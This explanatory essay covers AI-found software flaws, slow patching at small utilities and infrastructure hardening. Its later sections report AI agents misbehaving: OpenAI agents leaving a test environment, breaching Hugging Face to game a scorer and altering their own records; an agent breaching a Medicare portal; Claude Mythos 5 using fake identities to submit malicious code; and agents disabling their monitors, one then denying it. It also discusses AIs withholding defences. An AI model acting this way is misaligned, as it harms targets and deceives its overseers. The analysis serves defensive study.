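In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described how the company and six outside firms check a possible flaw. They reproduce it, reassess how serious it is, look for an existing fix, and write a report for the maintainers. There aren't enough skilled people to do this work. On 8 October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws, had reviewed about 6,000, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By 2 November it had almost 9,000 more possible flaws but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

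One way around the bottleneck is to send findings to maintainers unchecked. Anthropic did this with 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it reported, often because maintainers asked for it. In an early case, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox while Anthropic was still checking and submitting its first Firefox bug, and Mozilla asked for everything in bulk. Mozilla employs engineers who can sort through these reports, but many open-source projects don't.

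Daniel Stenberg has done this sorting for cURL. In May, he confirmed one vulnerability among five findings, ruling out three as false alarms and one as an ordinary bug. Many findings in this autumn's larger batch weren't vulnerabilities either. The outside firms' confirmation rate was much higher, at 94 percent, partly because they only had to judge whether a bug was real. Anthropic counts a real bug as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it, whereas Stenberg has to decide whether the bug endangers anyone who uses cURL.

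Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in choosing what to fix first. Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, and found that Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

### Fixing takes longer than reporting

In May, Anthropic said serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, so it probably understates how long patching takes. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

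By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6 percent. By November the share had doubled to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched had tripled to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. But they might decide that many of the remaining reports don't need a fix, and AI could help them write patches faster.

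Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Murphy and Stone cite a similar record from before the flood of AI reports. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, said that makers met its 90-day deadline for fixes, including extensions, on 96.9 percent of the flaws it reported. So open-source flaws seem to be fixed slowly mostly because too few people have the job of fixing them.

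Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). The credits are meant to pay for patching, automating patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But they don't directly supply more reviewers, and a scanning service announced at the same time still requires a person to approve every patch.

In June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to the model. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they included organisations in power, water and healthcare, and that many were suppliers whose software others depend on. A small water utility is unlikely to be among them, but the maker of its remote-access program could be. The utility might then benefit just by installing the patch.

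### Three months to install a patch

The dashboard counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers release a patch, even if no one has installed it. Installation is slow too. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, 2026). The water utility that got its patch in April and installed it in July was fairly typical.

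Known vulnerabilities stayed exposed for 87 days at organisations rated by Moody's, according to DIGIT's *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds* (2026), which cites February 2026 data on more than 9,000 of them. The organisations dealt with flaws used in ransomware attacks faster, in a median of 59 days. These figures count only flaws visible from the internet, so they don't show how long a pump controller behind a firewall goes unpatched. In any month of 2025, close to 40 percent of the organisations had a known exploited flaw more than 45 days old, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*.

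Attackers are usually faster, though estimates of how much faster vary widely. The security company Flashpoint found that the average time from a flaw's public disclosure to the first observed attack fell from 115 days in 2024 to 44 in 2025, according to DIGIT. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports Rapid7's average of three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after disclosure.

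Attacks began on average one day before the patch came out in 2024 and seven days before in 2025, according to figures from Google's researchers quoted in Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. Prompt patching can still stop some attacks despite these averages. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is seven days before the patch, but prompt patching would still have stopped the second attack.

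The benefit of faster patching depends on how attackers work. Suppose an exploit is ready on day 3 and the utility cuts its patching delay from 87 days to 43. A gang that works slowly through a list of targets now has 40 days to reach the utility instead of 84, so the utility is about half as likely to be hit. An AI that attacks every exposed utility on day 3 would get in either way. Against that attacker, the utility has to patch within three days or have some other defence.

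A utility doesn't have to patch every flaw quickly. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Microsoft security researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws. They advise defenders to start with exposed flaws that attackers are likely to exploit and that would do the most damage. This is good advice for a utility with one overworked technician, but the subset may be small partly because few people can write exploits. If AI makes exploits easier to write, attackers could use many more flaws. There was little sign of this by autumn 2026, when AI appeared in just 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, although investigators may not always be able to tell when attackers have used it.

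### Why small operators fall behind

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that people debating whether AI favours attack or defence usually assume defenders will respond to a growing threat. Google will, but many other organizations, which Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge", rely on old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication.

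A shortage of skilled attackers has so far protected small utilities, so neglecting security can be a reasonable gamble for them. Suppose breaking into a small utility takes $5,000 worth of a criminal's time, and one victim in ten pays a ransom of $20,000. An attack brings in $2,000 on average, so the criminal goes elsewhere. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the utility becomes worth attacking, even though nothing about it has changed. Moody's expects smaller companies to become more attractive targets as attacks get cheaper.

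Murphy and Stone's examples show that available patches often aren't installed. The 2017 WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses and severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day.

In March 2017, the American credit-reporting company Equifax updated most of its systems within days of learning about a critical flaw, but it missed one old web application. Chinese state hackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company took 76 days to notice the intrusion. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's computers, but Equifax hadn't acted on those recommendations in time.

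If a company with a security department could lose track of a server, a small hospital probably could too. Murphy and Stone think AI could help by automatically listing an organisation's machines and working out which ones a new flaw affects. But every organisation has a different mixture of equipment, so someone has to adapt the tool to each one. They also warn against waiting for an attack before spending money on security, as many organisations do. If many organisations are attacked at once, they will all be trying to hire the same few specialists, and even without that shortage the improvements could take years.

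### Equipment that can't stop for an update

A water utility's pump controllers are harder to patch than its office computers. They run day and night, and restarting one at the wrong moment could cut off the water or leave a valve half open. The staff may also have no spare controller to test an update on.

Even a utility willing to install a fix may have to wait for several other organisations. Anthropic's published list includes a high-severity flaw in open62541, an open-source library that helps industrial machines from different makers exchange data. If a utility's pump controller contains this library, the library's maintainers must first fix the flaw. The controller's maker then has to build the new version into its own software, test it and send out an update, and the utility has to schedule an outage to install it. If each of the three takes two months, which would not be unusually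 slow, the fix takes six months to reach the controller.

Murphy and Stone describe how people running web servers could quickly install the fix for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, while those with industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the makers to update their products. Where the maker had gone out of business, the fix never came.

### Putting the worst outcome out of reach

In Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, a portfolio manager at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, argues that operators of essential services should stop relying entirely on fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. Operators connected their equipment to networks because it was efficient and cheap, and put off dealing with the risk. For more than a decade, the laboratory has promoted an alternative called consequence-driven, cyber-informed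 engineering. Operators identify the functions that must not fail, study how their equipment delivers them, and redesign it, without having to disconnect everything, so that a digital attack can't cause the worst failures.

At the water utility, one of the worst failures would be a poisonous dose of chlorine. Suppose the town uses 4 million litres of water on an ordinary day and aims for 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which takes 8 kilograms a day. On the hottest days it uses twice as much water and needs 16 kilograms. The dosing pump can deliver 80 kilograms a day, and the utility relies on software to keep it at the right speed. An intruder who ran the pump at full speed on an ordinary day could raise the chlorine to 20 milligrams per litre, five times the American limit of 4.

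The utility could replace it with a pump that physically can't deliver more than 16 kilograms a day. At the town's average flow, an intruder could then reach at most 4 milligrams per litre. But at night, when the town might draw water at only a quarter of the average rate, the same pump at full speed would produce 16 milligrams per litre. An intruder could get a similar result by slowing the main water pumps.

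A better design would use the water's flow to drive the dosing pump through a small turbine and gears that allow at most 4 milligrams per litre. The software could still lower the dose, but no command could raise it above that limit. The gears would protect the town from an overdose whichever flaw the intruder used, including one that only a very capable AI could find, whereas a patch removes only one flaw.

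The gears wouldn't stop an intruder from turning the chlorine off, so the utility would also need a way to dose by hand or a reserve of treated water. The gears would also make some legitimate work harder. Engineers sometimes need a much stronger dose to disinfect a pipe after repairs, and a technician would have to come and change the gears. An AI might persuade the technician to change them unnecessarily, but to poison several towns it would have to persuade someone in each one.

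Steffenson argues that the cost of a one-time redesign compares increasingly well with the rising cost of monitoring and incident response, but gives no figures. Engineers would have to study each plant, so redesign wouldn't necessarily be quicker than patching. The approach is also easier to apply to physical processes than to information. Steffenson mentions banks among the critical services, but no physical device can prevent an intruder from altering account balances. A bank would need something like offline copies of its records.

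### Who would pay

Most small utilities can't afford fast patching or redesign on their own. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American foreign-policy research institute CSIS, recommends that Congress fund security work at local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. It also recommends that technology companies release some of their defensive AI tools as open source and lend technical experts.

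CSIS expects the federal government to coordinate this. A June 2026 executive order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to help AI companies and infrastructure operators find, verify and fix flaws together. CSIS wants the government to use the clearinghouse to decide which flaws matter most and to share general-purpose patches. A new federally funded research centre would collect data on break-ins so that operators could learn from attacks on others.

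CSIS also suggests a cheaper option, which is for small organisations to move their data to a large cloud company's servers. They can then share that company's defences and leave it to patch the servers. This could protect the water utility's billing records, but the pumps and their controllers have to stay in the town, and the connection to the cloud gives attackers another possible way in. CSIS acknowledges that old industrial systems will need expensive, custom-made solutions.

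Murphy and Stone want governments to subsidise security audits for small organisations or carry them out directly. They also want to let people sue companies that negligently lose their data, but they expect this to work better on large companies, since small ones may not know about the risk. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment could have the same weakness. The threat of a lawsuit also won't enable a utility to hire a second technician it can't afford.

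CSIS wants every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, but a typical organisation takes about that long to install one patch for a flaw that criminals are already using. Experts told Axios in July that they expected a gap of two to three years between attackers starting to automate and defenders seeing the benefits of AI. Outside money could shorten the gap for small utilities, but they would still need people on site to install the patches and change the pumps.

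## How much of the danger depends on breaking into computers

Patches and redesigned pumps help only against a plan that involves breaking into a computer. The value of hardening therefore depends on how many routes to catastrophe include a break-in and how much harm an attacker could do with break-ins alone.

### Routes with and without a break-in

The table lists ten routes that worry people in this debate. The first three are only steps towards a catastrophe, since an AI with a lot of money would still have to use it to cause harm. The list is surely incomplete, because a very capable AI might find a route nobody has thought of.

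| Route | Does it need a break-in? | How it could work without one |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a dangerous model | Usually | An employee copies the file |
| Obtaining computing power | No, but a break-in could provide more | Renting it |
| Obtaining money | No | Paid work, trading, donations |
| Disabling power or water | Usually | Physical sabotage |
| Reaching weapons | Usually | Persuading the people who control them |
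| Reaching a laboratory | Sometimes | Hiring it as a customer |
| Persuading people to do harm | No | Messages, calls and advice |
| Receiving authority from people who trust the AI | No | A contract or an order |
| Making a pathogen with legitimate supplies | No | Ordinary purchases |
| Making people gradually dependent on AI | No | Everyday use |

Even dangers that usually involve a break-in can arise without one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) cites a RAND study that identified 38 ways to steal a model's parameters. Some are attacks over the internet, but an employee could also copy them onto a drive, for money or under threat. Software patches wouldn't prevent that, but developers can guard against it with background checks and a rule that two people must approve any export.

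An AI could steal money, earn it or ask for it. Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with an online following, received $50,000 from the investor Marc Andreessen. It later became a millionaire on paper by promoting a cryptocurrency that a stranger had created. People gave it money partly because they enjoyed its performance, so few other AIs could do the same. North Korean operatives used a more ordinary method, getting remote jobs at more than 320 companies with the help of AI tools. The jobs presumably gave them both salaries and passwords.

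An AI agent can already buy some computing power with cryptocurrency, avoiding many of the identity checks that banks and large cloud companies carry out. But one such supplier advertised only hundreds of advanced chips, and a much larger purchase would probably require a registered business and human helpers. A stolen login to a large cloud company could provide far more computing power, at least until the company noticed. Securing those accounts might limit how much computing power a runaway AI could get, but it wouldn't stop the AI from running somewhere.

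Successful hardening could also push attackers towards persuasion. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together about fifty experts from universities, industry and government. Several expected AI to help defenders fix flaws so quickly that attackers would turn to deceiving people instead, and one pointed out that defences against deception are much weaker. Better-written software wouldn't have prevented a 2024 fraud in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

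Many break-ins begin with persuasion, so the routes in the table overlap. By one 2016 estimate, 91 percent of cyberattacks start with a deceptive email, though the exact figure is doubtful. If the night engineer's account can't raise the chlorine past a safe limit, it doesn't matter much whether an attacker stole the password or talked the engineer into using it.

Hardening helps less when an AI doesn't need to attack anything, because people grant it authority willingly, as they do in *AI 2027*, or come to depend on it without deciding to. A utility might let an AI run its pumps, leave two jobs unfilled when the operators retire, and find ten years later that nobody on the staff can run the plant without it. Regular practice at manual operation would still be useful, because the utility could then switch the AI off and keep the plant running.

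Computer security could do very little about a pathogen made with legitimate supplies. It could protect the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but someone whose order passed the screening would have no reason to attack that software. Protection would have to come from better screening and from the air filters and stockpiles that Buterin and Toner propose.

### The worst digital attacks so far

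Two of the most damaging digital attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, came within weeks of each other in 2017. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. WannaCry disrupted Britain's health service, and Russia created NotPetya. The Federation of American Scientists puts their combined cost at an estimated $14 billion, about $10 billion of it from NotPetya. The world economy produced about $80 trillion that year, so the attacks cost less than 0.02% of that.

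Attacks on physical services have done less damage, and people have mostly recovered from them quickly. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by working the switches at substations by hand. As Russia invaded in 2022, its hackers disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. The army soon switched to other communications, but the satellite company had to ship tens of thousands of replacement modems to its customers. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the several thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, which delayed Iran's nuclear programme without stopping it.

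Code can wreck heavy machinery. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, 30 lines of code shook a 27-ton diesel generator to pieces. But a real attacker has to understand someone else's equipment, and Stuxnet's makers reportedly had to obtain samples of the equipment they were targeting to practise on. Attackers who got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant seem to have wanted to cause an explosion, but they accidentally shut the plant down twice and were discovered. Many plants also have pressure-relief valves and other mechanical devices that no command can override.

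Ships and aircraft are harder to protect in this way because they can't always stop safely. In 2024 a cargo ship lost propulsion and brought down a bridge in Baltimore. The collapse closed the port, and replacing the bridge will cost $4 billion to $5 billion. That was an accident, but someone could cause a similar collapse deliberately by disabling a ship as it approached a bridge.

In the war in Ukraine, Russia's missiles and drones did vastly more damage than its digital attacks, even though Russia has some of the world's most capable hackers and launched an unprecedented number of digital attacks in 2022.

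### How much worse an AI could make them

These losses are a minimum estimate of what digital attacks can do. Oliver Stephenson, who wrote part of the Federation of American Scientists report, thinks "the upper limit to such damage is unclear".

Past cyberattacks did fairly little damage, partly because skilled attackers were scarce. An attack on industrial equipment can take months of preparation for a single site, and a software update there can undo that work. AI agents could prepare attacks on many sites at once and wait to launch them until all were ready.

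Governments have also restrained themselves. A country that crashed a rival's economy would expect retaliation, and might hurt its own companies too, as NotPetya hurt the Russian oil company Rosneft. A terrorist group or a misaligned AI might not care about either risk.

The number of simultaneous attacks matters because recovery depends on a limited number of specialists. Staff can often restore office computers from backups all at once, but engineers may have to reprogram industrial controllers one at a time. Suppose a country has 50 teams of these engineers, each needing three days per water plant. If an attacker disables 50 plants, all of them are working again in three days, but if the attacker disables 1,000, the last town waits 60 days. Most towns could probably get through three days on stored water and deliveries, but 60 days without treated water would be a disaster. A plant whose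 staff could run it by hand wouldn't have to wait for a team.

The insurance market Lloyd's modelled a major attack on a payments system and put the cost at $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years, including about $1.1 trillion in the United States. That is 250 times the cost of the two worms, but under 1 percent of world output over the same period. Financial losses are a poor measure of deaths, and the modelled attack wasn't on water or power. Even so, it seems unlikely that a digital attack alone could kill most of humanity, because many people would survive and could start making repairs. It could do much more harm if combined with another threat, for instance by cutting off hospitals during an epidemic.

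Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Stephenson puts the systems that control them first on his list of targets. An attacker might be able to start a nuclear war just by convincing one government that another had launched. People have already caused false alarms by accidentally loading training scenarios into live warning equipment. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so leaders would have very little time to check whether a warning was real.

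American commanders have judged the digital threat to their current nuclear systems to be fairly small, because the equipment is old and has few connections. Modernisation will probably add more. Some of the best hardening may be to leave nuclear equipment disconnected, even when connecting it would make it faster and more convenient.

### An attack by AI agents, as the defenders saw it

At the July 2025 meeting, the experts noted that AI systems had so far got round safeguards to finish a task only in controlled experiments. This happened in a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems.

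Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents got into several of the company's internal clusters (groups of linked servers). They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that three of the datasets were partial and contained solutions to a hacking test. OpenAI later said that its agents had also entered four accounts across four publicly available services, but it found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

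Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models, datasets and apps it hosts. It also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. These were probably the most important things to protect, because a tampered file could have spread the attack to developers around the world who download from the company. When the company published its account on 16 July, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data.

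The company's computers produce a constant stream of mostly harmless security records, and a language model picks out the ones that deserve attention. Several of these records together revealed the break-in. Investigators then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events, using an open-weight model because commercial models had refused much of the work. This let them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from false trails in hours instead of days.

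Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives a later count of 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or about three a minute. Most failed, but the agents replaced failed approaches so quickly that they still made steady progress, which would be harder for a human team.

They were also careless, repeating steps that had already worked, sending pointless commands and leaving behind the keys to files they had encrypted. Hugging Face therefore caught an unusually noisy intruder, and an AI that tried harder to stay hidden might have set off fewer alarms.

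The company closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials and tightened its rules about what can run on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through the clusters over a weekend, so this change suggests that alerts had been reaching people too slowly.

Cleaning up was a much bigger job than closing the weaknesses. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the servers, and it looked a lot like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Staff rebuilt any machine they weren't sure about from clean copies, which came to about a third of the company's infrastructure. An internet company can do this fairly quickly because it can start new servers from a stored image, but a water utility would find it much harder to rebuild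 a third of its pump controllers.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, discussed the attack with nearly 700 heads of security. They concluded that conventional defences are still necessary but not enough against an agent that will try any available path to its goal. The group advised organisations to practise restoring their systems from clean copies and to have an independent way to shut down their own riskiest agents.

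OpenAI was much slower than Hugging Face to notice the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring had failed, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack through its own monitoring. This is good evidence for hardening, though it comes from one well-equipped target.

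The agents don't seem to have been seeking lasting power. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack. By the time of the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce answers to the test without solving it properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers. A Hugging Face employee noticed that whenever the agents sent the cloud service a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

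An AI that wanted to stay in Hugging Face's systems would have had good reason to act differently, for instance by attracting less attention or waiting for months. The company's defences haven't been tested against an AI like that. But the attack does show that a misaligned AI would exploit ordinary security weaknesses, since these agents did so just to get a better test score.

The AIs also tried to alter the records of their own actions to hide their cheating from the scorer. An AI that will alter records to pass a test might also alter a victim's logs. Defenders who rely on detection should therefore keep copies of their logs where an intruder can't change them.

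### A health portal and thirty targets

By June 2026, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The delay matters more than the damage in this case. Organisations can't count on an AI's developer to warn them of a break-in, and until they know about it, they can't replace their passwords or check what the intruder changed.

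People have also deliberately used AI to break into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Humans built the system around the model and supervised the campaign, but the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself.

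The campaign succeeded against only "a handful" of its targets. If that means four or five, around 85 percent of the targets kept the attackers out. It is hard to tell whether good security stopped them, and some experts thought Anthropic should have explained more about how the operation worked. Outside researchers also doubted how effective the AI had been, since it had made up some of the data and credentials it reported stealing. Models have improved a lot since then, so the low success rate is weak evidence of what a similar group could do now.

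The hackers mostly used ordinary, freely available tools, and the AI mainly helped them work faster. As in the attack on Hugging Face, defenders therefore have a reason to deal with common weaknesses first. Anthropic could stop the campaign because the group was using a model that ran on Anthropic's computers. If the group had used an open-weight model, the targets would have had to depend much more on their own defences.

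### False identities

Another incident from July 2026 was less clearly a break-in. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

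Anyone can propose a change to most open-source projects, so an attacker can add malicious code by deceiving the people who decide whether to accept it, without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in GitHub. Someone calling himself Jia Tan did this to XZ Utils, a package that millions of Linux computers use. He gained its developer's trust by helping him for years, then used the access this gave him to add a backdoor. A programmer happened to notice it in 2024, before the altered version had spread widely.

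A deception like that used to take so much patience that few people would attempt it. An AI could maintain hundreds of friendly identities, each contributing to a different project. Many maintainers are short of time and would be glad of the help. Maintainers could check changes more carefully and require a second person to approve them, but the second approval gives no protection if it comes from another identity the AI controls.

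If one of these changes reached the utility's remote-access program, it would arrive as an official update from the maker. The utility would install it willingly, and sooner if it patched quickly. But the gears on the dosing pump would still limit how much chlorine the pump could add.

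## Whether AI built for defence can be trusted and kept from attackers

Defenders don't have enough people to find every flaw, check every update and watch every network, so they will have to give much of this work to AI. That AI might not be on their side. Even if it is, attackers may be able to use the same model, or a similar one, to find the flaws first.

### Defences that never get built

A misaligned AI could undermine the people it was protecting without attacking them, by doing most of its work well but neglecting the few defences that would stop it. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's copy of Buterin's essay, Abram Demski pointed out that if one invention would block a takeover, the AIs developing it could fail to come up with it or could produce a poor version.

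Tom Davidson wondered whether misaligned AIs could withhold good ideas for defence without being caught. If people noticed that an AI had left out an idea it should have had, they could train it to stop holding back, which might also remove its misalignment. He suggested a test in which the AI company's staff ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and human experts separately draw up their own 50. A great idea that appears only on the experts' list is some evidence that the AI is misaligned.

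Kokotajlo thought the AI could easily explain away such a gap, and used OpenAI as an analogy. If OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, he argued, they would be pioneering better ways to govern their own company and lobbying to make them compulsory for everyone. They weren't, but few people found this suspicious, because there was no consensus that they should be doing it. Similarly, an AI could make a show of funding all sorts of defensive projects except the ones that would work against it.

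Davidson replied that the company's employees would have a strong motive to check, since they wouldn't want to die. Kokotajlo didn't think motive was enough, because the employees would have to tell whether the AI just had slightly different priorities from theirs or was planning to kill them. He thought some would conclude that it was planning to kill them, but they wouldn't be able to persuade the rest.

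Lukas Finnveden thought the analogy depended on who was applying the pressure. A few non-profits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a lot, and he thought a company's whole staff had that kind of power over its AI. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about competitors, terrorists and China, while a few junior employees had doubts. By the end, they disagreed more about whether the company would be suspicious and less about whether a suspicious company could catch its AI. Davidson himself thought the company was unlikely to make the effort.

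Even a suspicious company would have trouble detecting that a very capable AI was withholding defences. If the AI could predict the experts' list, it could include everything on it and leave out only defences that no human would have thought of. People would still get every defence they could think of themselves, as long as the AI built each one properly.

Software makers could also test an AI by planting flaws and seeing whether it reports them. Suppose an AI deliberately keeps quiet about 1 percent of the flaws it finds, chosen at random. If the maker of the water utility's remote-access program plants 50, there is about a 40 percent chance that the AI conceals at least one. But honest systems miss flaws too, and the finalists in DARPA's challenge together missed 23 percent of the planted ones, so a single miss would be weak evidence of concealment. The test would also fail if the AI could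 recognise planted flaws, because it would then report all of them.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts in October while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Investigators would have even less evidence to interpret if an AI never proposed a defence.

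### When everyone has the same defender

Security software can cause widespread outages even without an attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 percent of the total. But many of them belonged to organisations that other people depended on, and Ee and Kraprayoon recall that the update took down "what felt like half the world's airports". CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time.

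AI defenders could share a defect and fail together. Suppose 1,000 water utilities rely on AI to guard their networks, and any given model has a 2 percent chance of a serious defect. On average, 20 utilities will be exposed, whether they all use one model or each uses a different one. If the models are different and fail independently, the number will nearly always be close to 20. If they all use one model, it will usually be zero, but there is a 2 percent chance that it will be 1,000. Repair teams could restore 20 plants within days but would need weeks to restore 1,000. A shared model is therefore a much worse hedge against catastrophe.

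The defect could also be deliberate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses tampering, in which someone interferes with an AI's development so that it behaves differently once people are using it. Researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives. Nobody has established whether an attacker could do this in practice, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it. Someone who did tamper with a widely used defensive model could have a way into every organisation that relied on it.

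Security products are already attractive targets because they have broad access to the networks they protect. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, where many organisations put their security equipment. An AI that watches the whole network and can install patches would probably have more access than those devices.

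Relying on one supplier is risky even if its model works perfectly. In June 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in response Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports. Security teams that had built their work around those models suddenly had to do without them.

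### Second opinions and proofs

Using several models helps only if they fail in different ways. Two models that each miss 10 percent of flaws will together miss only 1 percent if their misses are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if it misses exactly the same flaws as the first. Demski expects different companies to train their models in similar ways, and he noted that one AI's output can also get into another's training data and make the second behave like the first.

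Some products even share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and that the company's Claude Security product also runs on Mythos 5.2. A utility that bought a flaw scanner and a network monitor from different suppliers might find that both used this model.

A model from another developer should still catch many accidental errors. Even a weaker model can help, because checking that a reported flaw is real is usually easier than finding it. But a weaker model would miss flaws it can't recognise, so the stronger one could hide its best discoveries without being caught. And if the two models were misaligned and cooperated, as Finnveden fears, the second model's checks would be worthless.

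Machine-checked proofs are more promising for some jobs because people don't have to trust whoever wrote them. An untrusted AI could write the utility's dosing program and a proof that the program never orders more than a safe dose. The utility would still have to trust the program that checks the proof.

Thane Ruthenis fears that a superintelligence could exploit a bug in a proof checker. Using several checkers, written separately, would make this much harder. Ruthenis also thinks a superintelligence could exploit predictable mistakes in how people understand what they have been given. That problem is harder to deal with, because every checker could correctly accept a proof of something the utility had misunderstood.

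Proofs also can't cover everything defenders want from AI. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI has reported every flaw it noticed, or that it will raise the alarm about a new kind of intruder. Proofs therefore protect much better against an AI that writes bad code than against one that withholds flaws or warnings.

### Teaching AI to attack

Even a completely loyal AI would have to be kept from attackers, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder wants to fix it or use it. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should develop this skill deliberately. The attacker they have in mind is a criminal who wants money and is limited mainly by a shortage of skilled labour. Cheap attempts can fail often and still be profitable, so even an unreliable AI could help such a criminal attack thousands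 of small organisations, with a method tailored to each.

They think safeguards on models won't prevent this, partly because people can strip them from open-weight models. A model that reasons well about code can also work out attacks for itself, even if developers remove examples of attacks from its training data. And an attacker can get past filters for harmful requests by splitting the work into steps that each look harmless.

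Zhuo and colleagues also think that defenders, as well as finding flaws, need to know which ones attackers will use and how. An AI that tries to break in can show that one minor-looking flaw leads to the chlorine controls while fifty others lead nowhere. That would help maintainers who have thousands of unfixed reports. Hacking also suits training AI by trial and error, because it is easy to tell whether an exploit worked.

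They propose three ways to keep the skill away from attackers:

- Developers would measure each version's hacking ability and use the result to decide where it may run.
- The strongest agents would work only in "cyber ranges", isolated copies of real systems that keep records nobody can secretly alter.
- Developers would use what those agents learned to train separate agents that only detect intruders, diagnose flaws and repair them, and would release only those.

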